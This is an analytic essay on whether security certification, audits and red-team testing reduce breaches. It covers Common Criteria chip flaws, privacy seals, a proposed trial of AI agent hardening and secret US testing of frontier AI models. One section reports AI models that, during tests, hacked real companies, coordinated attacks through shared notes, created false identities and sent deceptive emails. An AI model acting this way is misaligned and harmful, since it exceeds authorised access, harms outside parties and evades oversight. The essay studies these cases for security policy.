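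Studying organisations that joined under pressure could help separate the scheme's effect from the carefulness of its members. The British government requires certification for some of its contracts, and 35% of the certified organisations in the survey gave this as their main reason for first joining. An insurer could compare how these organisations' claims changed after the requirement applied to them with how claims changed at similar firms without such a contract. It could also compare the claims of Plus holders and basic holders of the same size to see whether independent testing adds anything to a reviewed self-assessment.

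*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviews studies of how well different protections work, and is the best summary for a company deciding which work to do first. Managing the attack surface, which means controlling what attackers can reach, and installing updates quickly consistently ranked highest. Woods and Seymour have ties to the insurer Coalition. Insurers can see claims that outsiders can't, but they also have a commercial interest in which protections their clients adopt. The studies in the review can contain the same selection effects as other breach statistics, so the ranking is a sensible place to start but doesn't measure how many breaches each protection prevents.

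### Whether attackers run out of flaws

Fixing a flaw might make no difference if attackers can easily find another. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that would each let an attacker in, and the defenders fix 50. An attacker who searches at random is only 5% less likely to find a flaw with each search. But if attackers search the way defenders do, they tend to find the same flaws, and fixing those 50 could block most attacks.

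AI systems that search for vulnerabilities make it easier to measure the overlap between what defenders and attackers find. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* reports overlaps of 35% to 83% between runs. If a defender fixes everything found in one run and an attacker then runs the same model once, these figures imply that the defender has already removed between about half and nine tenths of what the attacker would have found. This is a good reason to scan more than once with the tools that attackers are likely to use.

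The benefit shrinks if the attacker has a better model, pays for many more runs, or strikes before the defender installs the fix. It also shrinks if the developer keeps adding new code. The argument that fixing flaws uses up the supply of them is therefore strongest for ordinary software with clear bugs and few changes, and weakest for jailbreaks, where it is hard to say what counts as one flaw.

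### How far ordinary IT is a guide to AI

Much of an AI product is ordinary software, and the evidence on updates and exposed services applies directly to that part. If a company leaves the database behind its chatbot open to the internet, an attacker can steal data from it as they could from any other exposed database.

Prompt injection resembles the site-specific flaws that Stock and colleagues reported more than it resembles an outdated copy of WordPress, which an owner can repair by installing an update. Hardly any of the site-specific flaws went away unless someone told the owner, and owners often took more than a week after reading the report to fix them. A business that uses an AI agent therefore can't rely on routine maintenance to remove such weaknesses, and has more to gain from someone looking for them.

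Many businesses also depend on the same few models. Stock and colleagues saw a small version of this when nine websites with the same flaw all became safe on the same day. They point out that such flaws often lie in a script from an outside supplier, so one report to the supplier can protect every site that uses it. A developer that hardens a popular model can likewise protect thousands of customers at once, though a new attack on that model can also threaten all of them at the same time.

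For AI agents, controlling what attackers can reach roughly means limiting what untrusted material the agent reads and what it can do afterwards. These limits could plausibly prevent losses, and the experiments on agents with restricted abilities are consistent with that, but the rankings from ordinary IT don't prove it.

Underreporting may be worse for AI because, as the 2026 agent contest showed, a hijacked agent can leave the user no sign of what it has done. A company might learn within minutes that a thief has encrypted its files, but never notice that its assistant sent one customer's address to a stranger. A low number of reported incidents would then be very weak evidence that few had occurred.

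### A trial that could measure the effect

A randomised trial could avoid most of these problems. An insurer or a supplier of AI agents could recruit several thousand businesses that use an agent to answer customers' email. Half of them, chosen at random, would receive scanning, red teaming and help with fixes straight away, and the other half would receive the same service a year later. Because the choice is random, the two halves should be similar in carefulness, size and appeal to criminals. Every business eventually gets the service, which makes the trial fairer and recruitment easier. If the testers discover a flaw that criminals are already using, they should tell all the businesses immediately, even though this makes the measured effect smaller.

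The organisers have to agree in advance on what counts as an incident. Policymakers have no such agreement for cybersecurity in general. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* criticises them for usually choosing an absolute, such as "defeat ransomware", when they do define the outcome they want. For this trial, an incident could be any case in which an outsider made the agent reveal private data or take an action its owner had not authorised. Failed attempts would not count. The organisers would record financial loss separately, so that one stolen address doesn't count as much as an emptied account.

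Researchers must also look equally hard for incidents in the tested and untested halves. If only the tested businesses get better monitoring, they will discover more incidents and the testing will seem to do harm. Investigators who don't know which half a business belongs to could examine a random sample of each agent's records. They could also plant fake customer details in every system and watch for anyone outside the company using them.

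The organisers should also measure exposure, because an agent that reads 10,000 messages a day from strangers gives attackers more chances than one that reads ten. They should report incidents per million messages as well as per business, and note what each agent has permission to do. Otherwise, if a business responds to the test by switching its agent off for half the week, the resulting drop in incidents will look like an effect of hardening.

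The number of businesses depends on how rare incidents are. Suppose that 2% of untested systems have an incident each year and that testing reduces this to 1%. The usual requirements are an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, and no more than a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none. With p₁ and p₂ as the two incident rates, the number of systems in each half is about

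n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the positions on the bell curve that correspond to those two requirements. The first bracket squared is 7.84, the second is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0001. The result is about 2,300 systems in each half, or 4,600 altogether. Changing the assumptions changes it a great deal:

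| Situation | Yearly rate without testing | Yearly rate with testing | Systems in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing halves incidents | 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| The same, but incidents are more common | 10% | 5% | 430 |
| The same as the first row, but investigators miss half of all incidents | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| The same as the first row, but half of the tested businesses fix nothing | 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |

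The last row is the most worrying because so few owners acted on the notices in the earlier trials. Helping businesses make the fixes may cost less than recruiting thousands more businesses. Even a trial with 10,800 systems in each half may be feasible, since Cyber Essentials issues more than 37,000 basic certificates a year. A trial of 4,600 would need only about one business for every eight of those certificates, but the businesses would all have to use AI agents.

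If testers find a weakness in one business's agent and the developer corrects the shared model, the businesses still waiting for the service also benefit, and the trial will underestimate the effect. A trial of this kind therefore works best for measures that each business takes by itself, such as removing permissions or adding a check before payments. To measure the effect of hardening the model, the organisers would have to randomly assign whole developers, and there are too few of them.

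Attackers who choose their targets can cause the opposite error. Suppose each half would normally have 20 incidents, but after hardening, attackers switch from ten of the tested businesses to ten untested ones. The trial would then record 10 incidents in the tested half and 30 in the untested half. This would suggest that hardening prevents two thirds of incidents, although the total is still 40. To detect this, the organisers could harden most businesses in some industries and only a few in others, then check whether untested businesses have more incidents in the heavily hardened industries.

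No trial of this kind is possible for the companies that build frontier models. If there were ten such companies and each had a 2% chance per year of having its model weights stolen, there would be one theft every five years on average. Several years without a theft would be unsurprising whether or not their security testing worked, and a single theft would not show that it had failed.

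## The record of certified products and audited firms

Certification has a long record in ordinary software, security chips, websites and company networks. Much of that record comes from Common Criteria, the IT product certification scheme that governments have used since about 2000.

### From security target to certificate

Suppose a company wants to certify a firewall, which controls the traffic into a network. It goes through these steps:

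1. The company draws a boundary around the part that it wants a laboratory to examine, called the target of evaluation. The boundary might include version 5.2 of the firewall software but leave out the web page where administrators change its settings.
2. It writes a security target, a document that lists the protections it claims for the product and its assumptions about how people will use it. The company usually starts from a protection profile, a template for one class of product, so that rival firewalls make similar claims.
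3. It chooses an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, if the profile leaves that open. The official descriptions rise from "functionally tested" at level 1 to "formally verified design and tested" at level 7. A plus sign, as in "level 4+", means that the company has added some requirements from higher levels.
4. An accredited laboratory checks the product and its documents against the security target.
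5. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate with a public report.

Countries in the scheme recognise one another's certificates, but since 2014 only those up to level 2 or for products that follow an internationally agreed profile. Some European countries accept higher levels from each other. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) say in *sec-certs* that an evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years.

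The level indicates how deeply the laboratory examined the product. A buyer can't judge the product's security from the level alone, because security also depends on what the company claimed. Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for a version of Windows whose security target assumed that every other system it communicated with was under the same management and followed the same rules. Shapiro, cited by Janovsky and colleagues, pointed out that the evaluation assumed a well-managed group of users with no hostile intentions. A computer connected to the internet doesn't meet those conditions, so the certificate was little evidence of how well Windows would withstand an attack from outside.

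Even the highest levels leave a gap of this kind. They require mathematical proof about the product's specification, but not proof that the finished code matches it.

### Whether higher levels go with fewer flaws

Janovsky and colleagues collected all 5,356 certificates on the scheme's official website, of which 1,631 were still active. Their program searched for each product in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws. It accepted a match only if the manufacturer and main version number were the same and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct.

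The program linked 362 certificates, or 6.8%, to a known flaw. That share is probably too low, because the program could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. Among those 684, the share was 53%, which is probably too high for certified products in general, because the database tends to list products with reported flaws. About 59% of the flaws became public after certification and the rest before it, though some of the earlier ones may be false matches or may lie in parts of the product that the certificate doesn't cover.

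The researchers then asked whether products that had passed stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe flaws while their certificates were valid. They measured severity by a standard score that experts give to each flaw. To compare the rankings, they used rank correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| What the evaluation required | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
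|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Control over versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Products certified at a higher assurance level therefore had somewhat less severe flaws, but hardly any fewer. Even the correlation with severity was modest, at −0.28, which means that the assurance level accounts for about 8% of the variation in the severity ranking.

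The certification level may not explain the milder flaws either. Companies tend to certify different kinds of product at different levels, and some kinds may have milder flaws anyway. Popular products also attract more researchers, who find more flaws in them. Janovsky and colleagues had to leave out smart cards, a large group at the higher levels, because smart card makers seldom report flaws to the database. Every product in the study was certified, so the results can't show whether certified products are safer than uncertified ones. The most common kinds of weakness were similar to those other researchers had found in open-source software, which is surprising given how expensive certification is.

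### Two flaws that evaluators missed for years

Security chips are a better test of the most demanding certification. These small processors store secret keys in bank cards, passports and computers, and they go through some of the scheme's strictest evaluations. Their makers keep them simple so that evaluators have less to examine.

In 2017, researchers published a flaw called ROCA in a software library for chips made by the German company Infineon. The library created keys for RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature whose public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from their product. Infineon's library chose primes with a particular structure, which narrowed the search enough for an attacker to recover the secret key for some common key lengths. The flaw had been present in devices certified at level 5+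 since at least 2012, according to *ROCA*, a page by CRoCS, the research group that discovered it.

Infineon had designed its own method for choosing primes and had not published it for outside cryptographers to study. According to the security target, the chip generated keys by the standard method. A German laboratory nevertheless approved the chip, and Germany's certification body, the BSI, issued the certificate. The evaluation thus failed at the basic task of checking a product against the claim made for it. In response, the BSI planned to require certification reports to mention any cryptography that departs from a recommended standard, but companies would still not have to publish their methods.

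Estonia had issued identity cards that used the vulnerable library, and citizens could also vote online with these cards. Janovsky and colleagues report that a memo about the flaw went to all EU members in June 2017. It named two affected products and the company that had built them around the chip, but not Infineon. The Estonian government did not learn that its own cards were vulnerable until early September, shortly before municipal elections. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that the government blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began replacing their certificates. Officials had found no evidence of identity theft.

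The second flaw lasted much longer. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) attacked a YubiKey, a small device people use to prove their identity when they log in. In a talk about the attack, Roche quoted Infineon's description of the YubiKey's chip family as enabling certification up to level 6+. Each time the chip signs a message, it uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the permanent key. The time taken by one step of the signing varied slightly with the secret number. Roche measured these differences with an electromagnetic probe, recovered the key and could then clone the device.

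Roche estimates that the flaw had been in Infineon's chips for 14 years and had gone through about 80 evaluations, all at one of the two highest grades for resistance to attack. A reader commenting at Schneier on Security (2024) quotes the paper's figure of just under 30 maintenance reviews of existing certificates, and argues that the case undermines trust in both Infineon and the evaluation process.

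If the 80 evaluations were independent and each had the same chance of finding the flaw, that chance was probably below 3.7%, by the rule of three. But they probably weren't independent, because laboratories that use the same methods, or rely on earlier results for the same library, can miss the same flaws, as two red teams with the same scanner can. In that case, the 80th certificate added almost no evidence against this flaw beyond what the first provided.

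The practical danger was smaller than the number of affected devices suggests. An attacker needs a few minutes with the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill. The calculation then took Roche about 24 hours, though more engineering could reduce that to less than an hour. On its page about the attack, NinjaLab, Roche's company, advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because logging in without one would expose them to fake login pages, a much more common danger. A product can also contain a vulnerable chip without being vulnerable itself. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that Germany's online identity card was safe from this attack, although some of the cards use the affected chips.

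### When a fix changes the certified version

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. A security update creates a new version that the laboratory has not examined. The customer must then choose between the certified version with a known flaw and the repaired version without a certificate. Installing the repair is usually safer, but a purchasing rule that requires certified products may lead the customer to keep the flawed version.

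When Roche published the attack in September 2024, Infineon already had a patch, but NinjaLab knew of no Common Criteria evaluation that the patch had passed. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had instead replaced Infineon's library with its own in new devices that May.

The scheme allows a company to make minor changes without a full new evaluation. The company analyses the effect of the change, and the certification body issues a maintenance report. Janovsky and colleagues found 25 such updates for products in which a flaw had become public after certification. One company had only changed the instructions, to make sure that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off. Another used an update three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several companies argued that the flaw lay outside the certified boundary, but gave their reasons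 in a document that outsiders can't read.

Certifiers also rarely withdraw a certificate because of a flaw. Neither the BSI nor its French counterpart revoked the certificates of products with the ROCA flaw. The BSI says it can withdraw a certificate only if it issued it on a false basis, such as wrong evidence from the company. Otherwise, it says, buyers should presume that a certificate loses value as attackers improve, and it is up to the vendor to request and pay for any new evaluation. Consistent with this, Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, which suggests early withdrawal, but only two of those products had a known flaw. A buyer who wants to know whether a certified product is safe today has to check the flaw databases as well as the list of valid certificates.

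AI systems would strain this arrangement further because developers change them so often. If an evaluation took six months and a developer updated its chatbot every month, the version in use would be about six updates ahead of the certified one when the certificate was issued.

### Which firms apply for a seal

A voluntary certificate can mislead even if the product never changes, because firms choose whether to apply. Firms with something to hide may want a certificate most, and a lax certifier will give them one, a problem economists call adverse selection.

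Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested the idea on privacy seals, the badges that websites display to reassure visitors. TRUSTe issued the best-known seal. Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose programs visited websites, signed up with single-use email addresses and installed the downloads on offer. SiteAdvisor recorded which sites sent floods of junk mail or spread unwanted software. Edelman disclosed being on the firm's advisory board.

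By this measure, 50 of 924 popular sites with the TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of more than half a million sites without it. Untrustworthy sites were more likely to have the seal than trustworthy ones (about 38 in every 10,000, compared with 17), so the seal was not a good sign. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for the sites' popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

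The seal had also become less reliable over time. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the first 28 holders, from January 1998, as untrustworthy, but it gave that rating to 3.4% of the 1,554 holders in January 2006. Edelman suggests that the reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites then profited from it.

TRUSTe had a reason not to be strict, because the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It relied mainly on the sites' own statements and on complaints from users. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later took Gratis to court, and the case revealed that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

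TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion of the study, which had circulated as a draft. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because if careless sites apply and TRUSTe makes them improve a little, they may still be worse than average. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal at one time, so his figures can't show how much each site improved, but they do show whether a visitor should trust a site more because it has a seal.

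SiteAdvisor also measured things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. The rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, for example, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. This is a fair defence of TRUSTe's checks, but most visitors would not have known that a site with a privacy seal could send them hundreds of emails a week.

A second seal, BBBOnLine, did better. The Better Business Bureau ran it, required applicants to belong to a local branch and examined them in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. At the average rate there would have been about seven, a difference small enough to be chance. The stricter checks also took time. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones. A scheme for AI products could face the same choice between examining each product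 properly and covering many.

Adverse selection doesn't affect every voluntary scheme. Cyber Essentials, for example, probably attracts careful firms. So a buyer has to consider who would want a particular certificate and how hard it is to get.

### Breach rates and who counts them

Certifiers often defend their schemes with figures about breaches. Businesses that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card companies created. Its defenders have long argued that no firm was fully compliant when it was breached.

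The argument has some merit, because an assessor may visit once a year, and a firm can easily let its protections lapse in between. But the standard has hundreds of requirements, and investigators examine a breached firm far more closely than assessors examine other firms, so they are likely to find some lapse, whether or not it let the attacker in.

Suppose 1,000 firms have passed their assessment, ten of them are breached, and investigators find a lapse at all ten. If an equally thorough investigation would find a lapse at 90% of the other firms too, there is a 35% chance of this result even if lapses make no difference to breaches. To show that compliance protects firms, investigators would have to examine a sample of unbreached firms just as closely. A customer can see only whether a supplier passed its last assessment, not whether it is fully compliant on a given day. The customer therefore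 needs to know the share of firms with a valid assessment that suffer a breach, which is 1% in this example, although the claim about full compliance makes it look like zero.

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies how companies protect health records and other sensitive data, says that fewer than 1% of the environments it has certified report a breach in a year. This is the certifier's figure about its own product, and it depends on customers reporting their breaches. An environment can also be a single system within a company, so a company with ten of them, each with an independent 1% risk, would have an almost 10% chance of at least one breach. Most importantly, the figure needs to be compared with the rate at similar companies without a certificate, and even then self-selection could explain part of any difference.

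### Audits that failed

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates for websites, which browsers use to tell a real site from an impostor. It had passed outside audits of its security. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke in and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that worked for any Google site. Somebody used that certificate to spy on people in Iran as they read their email. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it knew of, but did not tell the public. The public found out in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from his browser.

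Investigators from the security company Fox-IT found outdated software on DigiNotar's public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers they examined and a weak administrator password. All the servers that issued certificates belonged to one network domain, so an intruder with that password could reach them all. A red team would probably have found these basic faults within days. Browser makers stopped trusting all of the company's certificates, including the genuine ones. The Dutch government, which had used the certificates for its own websites, took control of the company's operations. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September, but only after the audits had reassured its customers for years.

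DigiNotar's auditors missed detectable faults. A more recent dispute, over the start-up Delve, is about whether anyone carried out real checks at all. Delve uses AI to help companies obtain security and privacy attestations such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a service provider protects its customers' data. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that an anonymous former client accused Delve of generating fake compliance reports and using supposedly American auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills. According to Inc., the accusations also include identical audit reports and invented evidence of security controls.

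Delve's founders deny this and call the accusations a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. The company says its reports resemble one another because the industry uses standard templates. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory, and several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, have announced they are moving to rivals. None of this proves fraud, and standard templates could explain much of the repeated wording, though they could not explain invented evidence. A customer who receives such a report can ask for records that only a real check would produce, such as the dates and results of tests on the supplier's own systems, and can check whether the auditor is qualified.

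False statements about compliance can also lead to criminal charges. Foley's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud* describes a US indictment announced in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that a former senior manager at a government contractor misrepresented the security compliance of a cloud platform that several federal agencies used, and obstructed a federal audit.

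### What certificates add to a test report

Despite these failures, a certificate gives a buyer several things that a developer's private test report usually doesn't. Every product certified against the same protection profile has to meet the same minimum requirements. A buyer can compare two certified firewalls claim by claim, whereas two red-team reports may describe different attacks on different parts of the product. The certificate also identifies the exact version, the laboratory and the body that approved the work, so it is clear whom to question when something goes wrong.

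Public records can be useful even when the evaluation missed the flaw. Janovsky and colleagues traced the certificates of the two products in the ROCA memo to two certified Infineon chips, then found more than a hundred other certificates that referred to the same chips. Anyone with a tool for this kind of search in June 2017 could have warned many of the affected customers without waiting for the vendor. The search did not lead directly to Estonia's identity card, because the card used a different chip with the same library. Records that listed software components as well as chips would have made that link easier to find.

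Naming a responsible body is less useful if that body loses nothing by being wrong. TRUSTe's terms told visitors not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and having them or a regulator publish the complaints they receive. Either change would give certifiers a reason to reject some of the firms that pay them.

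## Voluntary government testing in the United States since June 2026

The US government's programme for testing frontier AI models, which began in June 2026, allows developers to let officials examine a new model before release. Some of those officials have classified information that private testers lack. But a Common Criteria certificate comes with a public report on the product and its evaluation, and the US programme has published nothing comparable, so customers can't see what the officials tested or what they found.

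### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new route for attackers. One part of the order covers finding and repairing flaws in ordinary software, and another covers new models that could help people exploit such flaws.

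The order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning for software flaws, confirms that reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first and coordinates the distribution of patches.

For new models, the order sets out a separate process:

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold.
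2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

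The order bars reading this part as authorising compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a customer couldn't use it to sue officials for testing a model badly.

The White House had considered going further. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites a New York Times report from May that an order might give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials preferred a system that let the government see models first but not block them, which is closer to what the president signed.

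The benchmark measures capability, so a model could qualify as covered because it is excellent at breaking into networks, even if it obeys every hidden instruction in an email. Officials may also test a model's resistance to attack during the 30 days, but the order doesn't require it. The order also gives no specific role to CAISI, which has tested both capability and resistance to attack in the past. It mentions CAISI's parent body, NIST, only as one of the bodies the responsible agencies should consult.

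### The clearinghouse

The government launched the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. It takes in reported flaws, checks them and tries to stop teams from duplicating each other's scans and fixes, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Engineers from industry and government then decide what to repair first and work on the fixes. Officials planned to use closed AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos to search for flaws. At the launch, the administrators were still building a system to tell affected organisations about flaws without leaking a list of unrepaired weaknesses to attackers.

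The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) promises patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but gives no figures. To show that Gold Eagle reduces risk, the government would have to publish how many flaws it has confirmed, how long the repairs took and how many organisations installed them. The last figure matters most, since few of the network operators in the earlier experiment acted on the warnings. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the initiative's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share the flaws they find.

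Avoiding duplicate scans saves money, but if the Gold Eagle clearinghouse never lets two teams search the same code, nobody can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws remain. Gold Eagle could keep most of the savings and still allow an estimate by having two teams search a small, randomly chosen share of the code.

### Compulsion alongside the voluntary scheme

Ten days after the president signed the order, the government used other powers against a developer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic disabled access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June, after the government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. The government did not make the directive public.

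Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Two commercial AI models had therefore been subject to a form of licensing for 18 days. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, but the disclaimer covers only the part of the order in which it appears and does not affect export law.

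*US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) attributes the export controls to a worry that people could jailbreak the models. The government therefore used compulsion to address a weakness that the voluntary benchmark doesn't measure. It lifted the controls after Anthropic worked with officials to reduce the risks. The controls gave Anthropic a stronger incentive to fix the weakness than a private test report usually provides, but customers still need the test results to know how well the repaired safeguards work.

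Officials and industry sources disagree about how voluntary the rest of the process is. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 and had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. One source expected developers to need explicit government approval for their early partners. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

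Documents that the government later listed in a lawsuit support the sources' narrower claim about partners. They include 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model, the first dated 25 June. Clearing partners is different from approving a public release, and the list doesn't show what would happen to a developer that ignored the government's choice.

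### Models that attacked real companies during tests

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August. Nolan (2026) summarises the companies' explanations in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI researchers traced it to early May, when agents in a test of an unreleased model were struggling with their assigned security tasks. The agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work.

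In Meta's case, Irregular, an outside company testing the model Muse Spark 1.1, set up the test environment incorrectly, which gave the model access to the internet. The model found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. Irregular compared the set-up error to the one in Anthropic's case and stressed that the model had not escaped from a secure environment.

Government testers also had trouble. UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. The results therefore show what the models could do without those safeguards, and are much weaker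 evidence about the products customers use.

These cases are stronger evidence of hacking ability than a benchmark score, because the targets were real. They also show that a capability test can harm outsiders if the testers don't contain the model. Accreditation could check whether a laboratory can isolate the models it tests, as well as whether it can measure them. UK AISI has started work on new network controls and live monitoring in response to its own case.

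Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the US framework came only weeks after these breaches. But the agencies were working to a deadline set in June, so the timing doesn't prove that the breaches shaped the rules.

### A framework that the public cannot read

On 3 August, an official announced that the government had finished the framework, which sets the terms on which developers share their models. The next day, officials went through it with a small group of companies and told them that the government would not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the executive order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework.

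Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only models that are closed (the developer doesn't publish the weights), state of the art and a risk to national security. It doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several parts of the government review the model. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

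The sources also told Axios that officials had encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing this late makes the results more relevant to customers, because less is likely to change before release, but it leaves the developer less time to fix serious problems.

Excluding open models leaves a large gap. Nolan notes that some of the models that most worry officials in Washington are open ones from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A US developer of open models faces fewer demands, but its customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies may also decide not to take part if officials didn't brief them, because they know too little about the terms.

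On 1 September, the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, the names of the participants and the programme's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Eight days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups also asked for the framework to be published, in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*.

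The government then agreed with Protect Democracy on a narrower request, but it declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examines the government's letter of 30 October and the attached index. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total:

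| Record | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government cites on the programme's legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the law on sharing cyber information, confidential customer lists |

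The index contains no record described as the terms for joining Gold Eagle. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed up to early November.

### What earlier agreements produced

Voluntary government testing of AI models began before the order. *Trump signs executive order to review AI models before they’re released* (Feiner, 2026) reports that CAISI reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. UK AISI also tests models with their developers' cooperation.

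Some of the results are public, including the finding that new attacks hijacked a Claude agent far more often than known attacks had. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI broke them, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. Customers know it went unverified only because someone published that fact, and they might never learn of a similar case under the new framework.

When access is voluntary, even testers who publish their results have a reason to be tactful, because a developer they embarrass could refuse them access to its next model. A regulator with a legal right of access would have less to fear. The agreements show that voluntary testing can lead to repairs, but not how often developers repair what the testers find, because the public sees only the cases that somebody chose to report.

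### The case for a voluntary and secret programme

The most obvious advantage of voluntary testing is speed. The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, and OpenAI and Google were sharing models before the agencies had finished it. Forlini (2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. A Common Criteria evaluation can take months or years, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

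Thirty days is also enough for a serious test if the government assigns enough people. Ten testers working normal hours would put in about 1,760 hours, roughly what attackers spent on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers. But those attackers concentrated on one kind of safeguard. A team that also had to measure a model's hacking ability and try to hijack agents would have far less time for each task.

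The NSA can test for dangers that outsiders don't know about. For example, it might know of an attack method that a hostile government uses and check whether a model can reproduce it. A secret benchmark is also harder for developers to train their models on, so a good score is less likely to reflect practice on the same questions.

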